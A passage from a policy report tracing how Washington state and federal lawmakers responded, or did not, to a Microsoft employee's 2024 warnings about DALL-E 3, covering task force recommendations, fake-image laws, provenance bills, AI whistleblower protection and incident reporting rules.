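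Lawmakers changed the bill a good deal before it became law on 18 March, and the letter could still have influenced those changes. But complaints at the 30 January hearing that the bill left out business groups are a more obvious explanation for the biggest change. The Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report SB 5838* (2024) records these complaints and describes a version with nine members. The final law had 19 seats, including places for the technology, retail and hospitality industries. Three trade association representatives who testified that day were among Ferguson's first appointees, as listed by the Washington State Office of the Attorney General.

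In its preliminary report, the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force (2024) attributed Ferguson's request and the resulting law to "rapid developments" in AI and didn't credit Jones either.

The task force's remit was broad enough to include Jones's concerns. The law required members to identify high-risk uses of AI, review the legal remedies for harm, and propose guidelines under which high-risk systems would undergo "internal and external security testing" before release. The members came from government, labor, civil rights groups, universities and industry, and included Ryan Harkins, Microsoft's senior director of public policy. The Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) lists him as one of five co-chairs of the joint subcommittee on AI ethics and consumer protection, which drafted the recommendations closest to Jones's complaints.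 That gave Microsoft some influence over them, but the subcommittee still called for compulsory disclosure of training data and risk management practices.

The task force made eleven recommendations in two years and published its final report on 1 July 2026. The legislature had enacted four of them in whole or in part, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General (2026). Brewer (2026) tracked all eleven in *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report*, a lobbyist's update for an insurance trade group.

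| Recommendation | Bill | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for companion chatbots | HB 2225 | Enacted |
| Limits on AI in health insurance decisions | SB 5395 | Enacted |
| Disclosure of AI use by police | SB 6002 | Enacted for license plate readers only |
| Stronger law on AI-generated child sexual abuse material | SB 5105 | Enacted |
| Risk management for high-risk AI | HB 2157, SB 6284 | Failed |
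| Disclosure of training data | HB 1168 | Failed |
| Grants for AI innovation | HB 1833 | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |
| Guidelines for AI at work | Amendment to HB 1833 | Rejected |
| Permanent advisory body on new technology | None | No bill |
| Investment in science and technology education | None | No bill |
| Adoption of federal AI ethics principles | None | No bill |

None of the eleven deals with whistleblowers, a system for reporting AI incidents, or the general safety of image generators. The task force's interim report mentions that California requires incident reporting, but the task force didn't recommend the same for Washington.

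Two of the failed proposals come closest to Jones's concerns. He blamed DALL-E 3's problems on how OpenAI had trained it, and the training data proposal would have required developers to describe their datasets publicly, but not to remove anything from them. The high-risk proposal would have required companies to publish their strategies for managing risk, which resembles his demand that they disclose known dangers. However, Brewer's examples of "high-risk" AI are systems used in areas such as hiring, lending, insurance and housing, so HB 2157 might not have covered an image generator.

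Yuki Ishizuka, who represented the attorney general's office on the task force, explained at a panel covered by GeekWire (2026) why the broader bills failed. He said the bills that passed were narrower and addressed clearer harm to consumers, whereas "it's harder to connect broader governance or transparency bills to harm to people". Technology companies had also opposed the broader rules. Jones's letter was similarly hard to connect to harm to people, as it included no pictures.

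### New state laws

GeekWire described the spring 2026 measures as Washington's first AI regulations. One requires companion chatbots to remind users that they aren't human. Another stops medical insurers from denying coverage solely because of an AI assessment.

A company that breaks the chatbot law commits an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, the statute Ferguson would have needed in Jones's case in 2024. Consumers can also sue. For chatbots, the attorney general therefore no longer has to prove that a particular practice is deceptive. The law doesn't extend this to image generators.

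The state has also passed several laws about fake images. House Bill 1999 made it a crime to share fabricated intimate images of a real person without consent. The legislature was already considering it in early January 2024, before Jones wrote his letter and before the Taylor Swift pictures spread. House Bill 1205, the only AI bill to pass in 2025 according to GeekWire, made it a crime to distribute a forged digital likeness in order to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate someone. Both laws target people who misuse fake images, whereas Jones wanted to change the product that made them.

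House Bill 1170, enacted in 2026, is about detecting and disclosing AI-made content. The task force didn't recommend it, although the bill's sponsor, Representative Clyde Shavers, was a member. Disclosure helps people recognize a fake, but a generator could still draw teenagers with assault rifles as long as the picture was identifiable as AI-made.

Shavers's next proposal is closer to what Jones wanted. Brewer reports that Shavers is drafting a bill for 2027 that would give AI companies some protection from product liability claims if they document their risk testing and disclose known risks. Companies would also have to build age or content safeguards into products likely to reach minors. Jones raised each of these issues in 2024, but Brewer doesn't connect the draft to him. The bill relies on an incentive, so a company could decline the protection and not disclose its risks.

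### Federal measures on fake images

Congress has passed one major law on fake images, the Take It Down Act. Its sponsors introduced it in June 2024, and it became law on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. As of August 2026, it was the only enacted law in the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe. The act might have shortened the time the Swift pictures circulated, but it doesn't regulate what an image generator can produce.

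Cantwell introduced the COPIED Act in July 2024. It would create standards for content provenance, the information attached to a file that shows where it came from and whether AI made or altered it. The bill hasn't passed, but *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (Roll Call, March 2026) reported that Senator Marsha Blackburn planned to include Cantwell's provenance legislation in a larger bill.

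If Jones influenced any bill, it was probably the COPIED Act, because its sponsor chaired the committee whose staff had met him five months earlier. Still, nobody credits him, and the bill addresses a different problem, which is how to identify AI-generated content. Microsoft's pictures already carried a watermark, and Jones's complaint was about what they showed.

### Protection for employees

Like Jones, other AI employees warned of dangers that broke no particular law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws failed these other employees in 2024 because legislators had not yet made those dangers illegal.

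Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that the bill covers reports of federal violations and of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees need a reasonable belief, not proof, and can report to a supervisor with power to act, a regulator, or any member or committee of Congress. If their employer retaliates, they have to show only that the report was a contributing factor, and they can win reinstatement and double back pay. The research group LawAI considers the protection for reports of danger the bill's most important feature.

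The bill would have covered some of Jones's disclosures. His letters to Cantwell, Murray and Smith and the documents he gave Senate staff all went to people on its list of recipients. His letter to Ferguson probably wouldn't have qualified, since Gitau and colleagues recommend adding state attorneys general to that list. The bill also doesn't protect disclosures to the public, so it wouldn't have covered his LinkedIn post, the only disclosure he says Microsoft ordered him to withdraw.

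Even his letters to Congress might have led to a dispute. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase it doesn't define. Microsoft would have pointed to its investigation and its finding that the technique didn't work. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to remove this condition because employers can use almost any response as a defense, and Jones's case illustrates the problem. Jones would also have had to argue that disturbing pictures are a "substantial and specific danger", and it is far from certain that they are.

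The bill has made little progress. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the Senate version, showed it still before the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, where the Senate had sent it the day Grassley introduced it. It was still pending in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. Murray sits on that committee but had not cosponsored the bill. Only one of the committee's 23 members had, and that member was a Republican. Cantwell isn't among the five cosponsors Legisletter names, but the page also lists a sixth, an unnamed Democrat. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House version, and Smith doesn't seem to have taken a public position on it.

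AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* credits other people with influencing the bill. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to set up anonymous reporting, not retaliate against employees who disclosed risks, and stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism. Kokotajlo had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign such an agreement when he left the company.

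The evidence for this influence is fairly good. OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the federal securities regulator in July 2024, Grassley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about its agreements in August, and he introduced his bill the following May. Jones had asked for protection from retaliation four months before the Right to Warn letter, but nothing public connects him to Grassley. The Senate committee whose staff he met was neither the one Grassley led when he introduced the bill nor the one that received it.

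Whistleblower protection also appeared in a June 2026 discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It was part of a package that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that the package did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that whistleblower protections "deserve Congress's attention" but left them out of its minimum demands. That month, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that the Senate had no timetable for voting on any of three other AI bills.

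### A system for reporting AI risks

Congress hasn't created the reporting system Jones wanted. The closest proposal from any of the letter's four recipients is a framework that Cantwell published on 7 October 2026, a month before midterm elections that could have made her committee chair again. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) includes her call for "reporting of serious failures". Developers of the most advanced models would have to report safety incidents and publicly disclose potential risks, and government and independent experts would test the models continuously. The framework has no legislative text, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) cites a committee aide as saying that later discussions would settle how to enforce it.

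Outside testing would fill a gap in Jones's own proposal. But the framework makes developers responsible for reporting incidents, and in his case the companies would have said there was no incident to report. Its safety standards also focus on catastrophes, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control, rather than offensive pictures.

There is no sign that the framework came from Jones. The committee's announcement describes many of its principles as ones Cantwell has promoted for years, and Roll Call mentions a sharp recent rise in safety concerns about the industry. By contrast, Senator Todd Young's office (2026) credits a federal advisory committee's reports for some provisions of another AI bill, which he and Cantwell sponsored.

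California went further with Senate Bill 53, which its governor signed in September 2025. AIWI says the Right to Warn case influenced this law too. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, which must also accept reports from the public. The largest developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the status of their reports.

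Jones wouldn't have qualified for the law's employee protections, though. They cover violations of the law and dangers from catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed which employees the law protects. The final text covers those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but Jones was testing image generators on his own initiative.

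Even this system might not last, because a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override state laws on AI transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including California's. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that a court could strike down the bill's transparency requirements for companies but leave its ban on state rules in place.
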